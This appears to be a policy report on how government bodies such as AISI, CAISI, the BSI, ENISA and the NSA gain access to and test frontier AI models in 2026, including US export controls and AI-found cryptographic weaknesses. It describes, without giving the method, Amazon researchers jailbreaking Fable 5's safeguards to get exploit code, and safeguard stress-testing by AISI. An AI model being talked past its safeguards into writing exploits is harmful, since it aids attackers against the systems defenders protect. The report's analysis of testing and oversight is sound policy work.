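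The digital and interior ministries set up the institute together, according to Invest in Berlin. Two existing agencies form what the government calls its "nucleus". The BSI, which answers to the interior ministry, handles security, including hacking, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety. The institute has no permanent legal form yet and operates as a "virtual" institution that draws on the two agencies' existing capacities. In July the government told parliament that it couldn't yet give details of the long-term structure.

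The digital ministry said the nucleus was working by early August. On 31 August the government formally announced the institute and chose to base its first phase in Berlin, close to the ministries the institute will advise. The states of Saarland and Bavaria had both campaigned to host it, and the location for the second phase remains open. The ministry said the nucleus was already in contact with its French and British counterparts and the AI Office, but didn't mention tests of any model.

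Using the BSI gave the institute a quick start but also tied it to a regulator. The government and the BSI say the institute itself won't regulate anyone, but the BSI has enforcement powers over information security, and the other founding agency, the Federal Network Agency, is Germany's central enforcer of the AI Act. A developer might fear that the network agency would use something it learned from a confidential test to ask the Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, not confidential details about a particular developer.

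That might reassure developers, but it would make the BSI less useful. The NCSC could explain the Zero Energy results to British companies because it had worked on the range with AISI. AISI and the NCSC can work that closely partly because neither regulates AI developers. If the BSI learned only that "some models" had become better at breaking into Windows networks, it could tell a German hospital little more than the hospital could read in a British report.

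Pralle and colleagues also think the institute could become a state-owned limited company like SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation. Federally funded bodies usually can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. A special law lets SPRIND make exceptions to this rule for compelling reasons and carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years. Both freedoms would suit an institute that has to compete with AI companies for staff and change its plans at short notice. But to have them, the institute would need similar exemptions from parliament, even if it became a company. For now, Germany depends heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share.

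### Why Europe was late

One explanation is that regulation deters developers. The Commission negotiated for access to Mythos on ENISA's behalf while preparing to enforce the AI Act against Anthropic, the model's owner. Anthropic had reason to be cautious, because a test could produce evidence for a later case against it. The worry about the German institute's founders follows the same logic. Caroli's remark suggests another incentive, since a developer can try to avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model off the European market.

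There is little evidence that such fears drove Anthropic's decision. The company had signed the code of practice, and it said it restricted access because of the danger of misuse. OpenAI, which faces the same law, was offering access in May and gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra almost at once. ENISA received Mythos 5 a month after the AI Office gained its powers, when a developer worried about enforcement should have been more reluctant to share it. Many bodies with no power over AI developers also had to wait, including Canada's Cyber Centre and America's own CISA, which both went without Mythos that spring.

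The Decoder favours a different explanation, that Europe lacked a public body able to deal with developers at their technical level. AISI had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and had tested three frontier models before their launch. The AI Office had a safety unit, but rigid pay and months of internal procedure made its posts hard to fill. The Commission's admission about the shortage of European evaluators supports this view, as does Bitkom's complaint about Germany, though Bitkom was arguing for a new institute.

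This explanation fits what happened in April better. Anthropic could expect AISI to find weaknesses in its model that the company had missed, because AISI had done so before. No EU body had a similar record. But technical skill doesn't fully explain who got access. The BSI is an established technical agency, yet it got only conversations. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, founded in early 2025, doesn't seem to have secured early access either. ENISA had no new evaluation institute behind it when Anthropic gave it the model in September, and AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 despite its expertise.

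The negotiations over security and the American restriction explain the months after June better than either theory does. Europe was probably left out at the start because it lacked a trusted tester, a gap that the plans for 2027 at least address. It is harder to rule out that deterrence will matter in the future. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI this winter, their next releases will show whether they still give ENISA new models while another part of the EU is investigating them.

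## Allied agencies and Washington's control of access

Britain, Canada and the European Union all depend on American companies for access to the strongest models, and in 2026 the US government interrupted that access twice. In June it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. In September it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

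### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

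At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including its foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

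Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, for which they had offered only verbal evidence. But a senior White House official told Politico that export controls "were a last resort after begging them for hours to ...", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

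Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. The company argued that no developer could release anything if regulators recalled every model with a weakness like this. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

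Anthropic's later tests support the objection. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government has published nothing to contradict it, and the company says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have feared that a bypass for routine work would lead to one for dangerous work. That is a reason to investigate quickly, but a weak reason to cut off every user abroad.

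### A doubtful legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter takes effect without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires. In an early analysis, Lawfare found this framework at least plausible on its face.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its text raised more doubts. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, so a British hospital needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence agency. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

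It is also unclear whether using Fable 5 counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

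Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls; Anthropic did not sue. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none was required to (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau therefore did not have to ask the NSA or CAISI whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

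### What defenders lost

Alex Stamos, who had mocked Anthropic's marketing in April, led an open letter against the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported just over 40 signatures on the evening of Sunday 14 June, and an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), later reported more than 100. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers because other leading models had the same weakness. They asked the government to lift the order and to assess such risks openly and scientifically in future. Many of them sell security services and wanted the model for their work, but that work also made them well placed to say what defenders would lose.

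Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his officials lobby the White House over the weekend to exempt Britain from the order, but they were told there was "zero chance", according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The order made no exception even for staff at AISI, which had spent part of the previous weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards to help Anthropic strengthen them.

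The effect on other allied agencies is less certain. ENISA hadn't yet been able to use Mythos, so the EU lost only an offer of access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as the EU losing the model days after Anthropic offered it. Canada's Cyber Centre had joined Glasswing a week before Mythos 5 came out. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so the centre should have been able to keep using Mythos Preview. The best-documented loss was in the US, where some NSA analysts and the agency's red teams lost access, according to a US official cited by Defense One.

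### How access returned

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved American organisations; foreign partners still waiting |
| 10 September | General public worldwide | The European Commission confirms that ENISA has it |

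Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Giving foreign agencies access to Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but Anthropic went on "coordinating" with the government over which foreign partners could have it. For allied agencies, this informal arrangement lasted much longer than the legal restriction. Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

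Anthropic expanded its commitments to the US government, promising designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also provide engineers and computing power to help the agencies test them. The company made no such promise to allied governments, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

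It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. An allied government that had accepted such a scale could have used it to argue for an exemption, which would have been a stronger case than appealing to its friendship with Washington.

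### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while the controls were still in force, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement. The American signatories were David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA. The others were Richard Horne of Britain's NCSC, Rajiv Gupta of Canada's Cyber Centre, Stephanie Crowe of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and Catriona Robinson of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

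The agencies warned that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They said AI was already shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They asked boards and chief executives, not only technical staff, to take responsibility. The steps they recommended, from faster updates to rehearsing for a breach, were close to the Cyber Centre's advice of 24 June, and the agencies conceded that none of them was new.

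It also told defenders to use AI because attackers were already using it. That day, staff at the agencies run by four of the six signatories could not lawfully use Anthropic's two newest models.

The statement calls the partnership "deep and transparent", but it mentions members sharing only information about cyber threats, not models or test results. An agency can sign a warning like this without having used the latest model, since AISI had published its results on Mythos Preview and the NSA could brief its partners on anything more sensitive. A joint warning is therefore good evidence that the agencies agree about the danger, but not that they have equal access to the models.

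Intelligence agencies can usually choose to share threat reports they wrote with an ally. A frontier model belongs to a company, which gives access on conditions, and in June the company also needed a licence to do so. Test results fall between the two. Without giving GCHQ access to a model, the NSA could tell it that the model had broken into a certain kind of network, and GCHQ could warn British companies. But GCHQ would have to trust the NSA's test, and it couldn't try the model on the systems Britain cares about most. Whether the NSA shares such results is not public.

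### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. Publicly, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

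Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), US officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American and that Washington had applied the same policy to every new frontier model.

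If so, the policy had not always kept AISI out, since AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards in June and GPT-6 Astra in early September, both before release. American agencies may have seen those models first and finished early enough for AISI to test them. It is also unclear when ONCD made its request, and therefore whether the request explains the decision about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to offer that model to more partners, at home and abroad.

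Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic hadn't singled out Britain. He added that the institute could still test models that marked "industry-wide capability jumps", Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported. The timing was still awkward, because the request became public two days after Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

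People outside the government disagreed about how much Britain could do. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, thought it "unserious" for any British AI strategy to rely on AISI for more than two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law requiring this could work for models sold in Britain, but it would have had little power over Mythos 5.1, which wasn't on sale there.

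The White House reversed course within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access. Rozen, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, called this a softer stance on international AI safety. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Politico's report hadn't mentioned Google. He cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

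Firmer evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested for four days in November before OpenAI released it. This confirms that AISI had early access to one OpenAI model, but not that it has received Mythos 5.1 or that Anthropic will give it the next Mythos.

### Testing in turn or together

Washington has a serious case for testing new models before its allies do. If a model can find unknown flaws in classified networks within hours, as Mythos reportedly did in an NSA exercise, American agencies will want to know about those flaws before anyone else can find them. A model with its safeguards removed for testing is also a powerful hacking tool, and each additional tester adds to the risk that it leaks. Some American tests also compare a model's output with secrets that the government may not want to show even to Britain.

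Repairing US systems can take much longer than the 30 days the June order allows for examining a model. If allies have to wait until American systems are secure, they may wait for most of a model's useful life, but if they get the model as soon as the tests are over, many of the flaws in those systems will still be unrepaired.

Denying allies access also does little to prevent the most dangerous kind of leak, the theft of a model's weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security wouldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Such a state would target the developer, which holds the weights. Outside testers mostly send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines, so giving AISI access adds some risk of misuse but less risk of theft.

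The June episode is the best argument for a second opinion. A single report from Amazon persuaded officials that Fable 5 was dangerous, and they most needed to know whether weaker models could do the same things. AISI had just spent weeks on Fable 5's safeguards and could probably have helped answer that over a weekend. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the US government loses a useful check when it denies the British access.

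The two institutes have also worked together, examining o1 in 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. But two teams that share a test and a setup may share a mistake, so it would be better for each to run some tests alone and compare the results afterwards.

Joint testing is also faster than testing in turn. Mythos 5.1 came out 84 days after Mythos 5. A 30-day American review followed by a 30-day British one would take 60 of those days, and few developers would hold back a product for that long. In practice, the ally would get the model only a few days before release, or after release, as ENISA did with Mythos 5.

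Sharing access with allies also helps defend American systems, because American and allied hospitals run much of the same software. A flaw that the NCSC finds and reports to Microsoft gets fixed for Americans too. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared emergency, such as an AI-enabled financial crash. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence research institute RUSI, warns that countries which could lose access to a model overnight will put more effort into their own or rely on open-weight ones, including Chinese models. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would benefit from such a shift, told Axios that governments were concluding they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

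The most common proposal is to put the terms of access in writing. RUSI wants governments and developers to publish what triggers a review and what makes someone a trusted partner, and to limit how long any privileged access lasts. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A president determined to break such a guarantee still could, but Britain had none to cite when it asked for an exemption in June.

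A sensible compromise would give American agencies a short, fixed head start, perhaps a week, to check their most sensitive networks. AISI would then join the tests while the developer could still change the safeguards. Washington could keep its classified comparisons to itself. This would protect most of what Washington has good reason to protect. It may resemble what happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, though neither government has said whether American testers had the model before AISI's four days of access.

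## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

In the months before December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both were testing unreleased models. They told the US government, which warned the public on 2 December without naming the algorithms affected. In this case, the agencies had to assess a mathematical finding rather than a model.

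### What public-key cryptography protects

Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In older systems, both sides have to share a secret key beforehand, which is impractical for a shopper and an online shop that have never dealt with each other. Public-key cryptography gives the shop two linked keys. The shop publishes one, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the other private to unlock it. The shop can also sign a file with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Signatures let a browser confirm that it has reached the real bank and a phone confirm that an update came from its maker. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) lists starting a car and paying for groceries among the everyday tasks that depend on encryption.

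A calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo links the two keys. Gongora's *Digital security* gives the example of multiplying two large prime numbers. Anyone can work out that 61 × 53 = 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and ordinary computers can't do it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Of the two main families of public-key systems, RSA depends on this problem and elliptic curve cryptography depends on a different one.

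Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because people have looked for shortcuts for decades without finding one that is fast enough. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut, and its importance depends on how much work an attacker still has to do. If the best attack on a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish it. If someone made the attack 67 million times faster, the machine would still need about 160,000 years, but the same speedup could make a system with a smaller security margin practical to break. *When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) therefore warns that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break the cryptography people use.

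This kind of weakness is also harder to fix than a software flaw. Every product that uses the algorithm has the weakness, however carefully it was programmed, and the usual remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere.

Replacements already exist because of an earlier concern about quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's public-key systems. No such computer exists yet, but in 2024 NIST published three post-quantum standards for algorithms that run on ordinary computers and use different mathematics. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments want to switch early because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have the means, a practice that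 the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) calls "harvest now, decrypt later".

### From private reports to a public warning

Anthropic had already shown in July that its models could do original work in this field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

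The later discoveries stayed private for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI in the summer that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

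Rumours were spreading by late November. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, and many people assumed the rumours had been about these. The main result was a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods only on keys far larger than anyone uses. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a newly formed group of more than 20 outside cryptographers reviewed the algorithm and found that it fell far short of compromising NIST's standards.

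Two days later, three US agencies confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NSA separately urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified information and military command, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* presented this call as following Anthropic's lattice papers. But British officials said the unpublished discoveries were separate from those papers, as IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* reported, and the developers later said so too.

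On 3 December Britain's NCSC, which the US government had briefed, also confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters, without giving details, that the discovery was new and "valid" and concerned algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement on 5 December. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

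### How serious they said it was

All the bodies that knew the details said there was no emergency, but their wording differed. ONCD, the NSA and CISA saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the NCSC agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic said the findings weren't "an immediate threat to the public". But the NSA wrote in its own advisory that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. When asked what was affected, he said people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was.

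These statements are compatible if the danger is how long the repair will take. An attack that nobody can carry out today is still serious if hospitals need eight years to replace the algorithm and attackers need only three to develop the ability to break it. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also leaves open the possibility of a threat to a few valuable targets, though no agency said there was one. Outsiders can't check any of this without knowing which algorithms are involved or how much computing power an attack would need.

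### Judging a discovery

When AISI tested models on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, success was easy to recognise because a model either recovered the password hash or didn't. Some cryptographic attacks are just as easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. But a result that speeds up an attack and leaves it far too slow to run can't be checked this way. A computer can verify a formal proof of the result, but Green points out that a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and human experts often have to check that the statement means what its authors think.

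Once the agencies had decided that the discovery was real, they had to choose whom to tell. A bank can't replace an algorithm if it doesn't know there is a problem, but a detailed warning would also show attackers where to look. The US government told Britain, and at least one large internet company received a briefing. Everyone else learned only that they should move to the new standards. For most organisations that was enough, because the remedy is the same whichever older public-key algorithm is weak.

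Warning people without telling them what was wrong was less satisfactory for those who had to decide what to replace first. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, complained of having to rely on "whisper networks". Ethereum depends on elliptic curves, and Buterin no longer considered the cryptography behind its validators comfortably safe. Bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value within a week. Some of that fall may reflect fear of an attack that doesn't exist, which a warning without details can cause.

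The agencies also had to decide how quickly everyone should migrate, though most of the dates were already set. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a June order that put the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director in charge of the national migration, with the NSA among the bodies giving guidance. The NSA has more influence over national security systems, whose schedule appears in ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

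| Whose systems | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New commercial equipment must support quantum-resistant algorithms | From 2027 |
| US national security systems | Old equipment that can't run them goes out of use | By 2030 |
| Other US federal agencies | High-value systems move, for certain uses | 2030 or 2031 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority services move | 2031 |
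| United Kingdom | Everything else moves | 2035 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own systems move, critical ones first | First half of 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which know the weaknesses best, brought forward their dates, which had been several years away. The NCSC kept 2031 and 2035, and Whitehouse called that timetable "sufficient" but said it would stay under review. They don't necessarily disagree about the danger, since an AI company runs mostly modern software, whereas Britain's dates have to work for railways and airports. Whitehouse compared the job with the repairs before the year 2000, when engineers had to check systems all over the world, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. He also said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The internal networks of large organisations are taking longer.

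The NSA told system owners to list everything that depends on the old algorithms and to give priority to replacing firmware signatures, which a device uses to check its built-in software. Owners may be unable to change the part of a device that checks these signatures, so if attackers learn to forge them, the device could accept malicious software for as long as it stays in service. The agency also wants new systems to let their owners swap algorithms easily, because the replacements may also have weaknesses.

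### What the codebreakers knew and what they had to be told

For decades, the NSA and GCHQ have employed mathematicians to break ciphers. GCHQ worked out a form of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics did, and kept it secret until 1997. People with this background can judge how much work a new result would save an attacker. They may also know how much computing power a hostile intelligence service has, and which old messages it has probably stored.

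AISI's hacking tasks include some on breaking encryption, but its staff know the answers to these in advance. They may be very good at getting a model to produce a new attack and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Checking a new attack takes specialists in the relevant branch of mathematics, and an institute that tests models for many dangers can't keep one for every branch.

VandeHei goes further and writes that the NSA is the only federal agency that can both attack-test top models and handle an encryption crisis. That claim undervalues the Commerce Department, where CAISI tests frontier models and NIST runs the process that produced the post-quantum standards. The review of the lattice papers also shows that academic cryptographers can assess a result quickly once a developer shares it. The NSA's clearest advantage is its knowledge of classified systems and foreign spies.

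As far as outsiders know, the NSA did not get the discovery itself from that knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had the unreleased models and chose what to investigate, and they say they reported the weaknesses promptly. If they had stayed silent, the 30-day review under the June order on frontier models might have missed them. The review measures how well a model can hack, but finding a new result in mathematics may take months of work on a problem that the reviewers never thought to set.

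The NSA is considering a requirement that it see any significant result from AI-assisted codebreaking first, according to The Block, citing a Reuters report of 6 December. This suggests that the agency can't count on finding such results itself. Because the NSA also breaks foreign codes, early access would help it attack as well as defend.

### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA wanted the companies to limit such work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Three days earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI had stopped some of this work.

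In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies explained why they test their models' cryptographic abilities and said that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They didn't mention a request or a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report, took the statement to mean that the tests were continuing. The next day, Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google's research reportedly almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reported the request but wasn't sure that every company had complied.

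The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company could test what a new model can do before releasing it and still stop its researchers from developing further attacks. The joint statement defends testing but doesn't deny a pause, so some kind of pause is likely, though its scope and length are unknown. If the companies agreed to one, they also argued publicly against the reasoning behind it.

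It is also unclear whether a company could refuse. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves of it. According to Reuters, the NSA has now shown the companies draft rules. Besides the first look, these might require security clearances for people doing sensitive work and limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would become binding or who would enforce them.

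### Restricting the research

Supporters of a restriction can argue that an attack on a widely used algorithm is unusually dangerous to keep, because the repair takes years, while a browser maker can often fix a flaw within weeks. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption itself, VandeHei reports, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Thieves cannot steal an attack that nobody has written down. Supporters can also point to the messages that spies have already copied, which no later upgrade can protect. A few more years without a working attack would leave some of those secrets too old to matter.

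Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposes slowing the research. She argues for careful disclosure rather than publishing everything, but thinks no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses later and tell nobody, leaving defenders without warning. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, similarly told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

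Whether a pause would help depends on how far behind rivals are. Models more advanced than any on sale found the weaknesses, so a pause might give organisations a year or two before a rival has a model as good. That time would be valuable only if they used it to replace their algorithms. The pause would also have to stay secret or come with a warning, because rivals who learn that American models have found something will know that the search is worthwhile. They have already learned this from the NSA's public warning and the leaks.

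A general pause would also stop people from testing the replacements. Governments are telling everyone to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Anthropic said its November results, though harmless in practice, lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both standards use. If those standards have a serious weakness, it would be far better to find it in 2027 than after a decade of installing them. HAWK shows the benefit of finding weaknesses early, since its designers could drop it before anyone relied on it. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is already changing its algorithms.

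HAWK was only a candidate, but the December weaknesses are in algorithms that people use every day. Secrecy makes sense for attacks on those algorithms, not for the whole field. Small teams with tight security could keep studying them and report to the NSA and NIST, while researchers attacked proposed and newly adopted standards more openly. The outside group that reviewed the lattice papers also asked AI companies to say which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them. Those reports would be of little use to a thief but would help everyone else choose what to install. Mandatory clearances would hinder this work, because American clearances normally go only to citizens and many of the world's best cryptographers are not American.

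## Staff, money, computing power and time compared

Britain gives AISI £66 million a year. The United States gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, although most of the leading developers are American. The signals intelligence agencies are far bigger than either, but most of their staff do not work on testing AI models, so the table counts testers separately.

| Body | Staff who test AI | All staff | Budget | Computing power | Classified facilities | Access to closed models |
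|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff (before July 2026) | — | £66m a year; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | Priority use of public computers worth over £1.5bn | — | Voluntary |
| CAISI | Unknown | Under a third of AISI's (mid-2026) | $10m for 2026, plus about $5m from a loan | Rents cloud servers; total unknown | Its agreements allow classified testing | Voluntary |
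| NSA's AI centre | Unknown | Unknown | Secret | Secret | Yes | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to partners |
| CSE, with the Cyber Centre | — | 4,178 (March 2026) | — | — | Yes | Member of Project Glasswing |
| BSI | — | — | — | — | — | Talks with Anthropic in April; no known access |
| ENISA | — | — | — | Secure test platform due by the end of 2026 | — | By agreement; only the EU's AI Office can demand it |

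A dash means that a figure is missing, though it may not be secret. CSE, the BSI and ENISA all publish budgets, but these cover far more than AI.

AISI's figures come from its own description of its resources, which predates the July reorganisation. Not all of its technical staff test AI models' hacking abilities, as AISI also studies how to keep AI systems under control and how they might influence people's views. The Canadian total, from Communications Security Establishment Canada's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), includes part-time and casual workers and is 337 higher than a year earlier. The NSA figure is only a rough guide to its size. VandeHei writes that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work in the compound that holds its headquarters.

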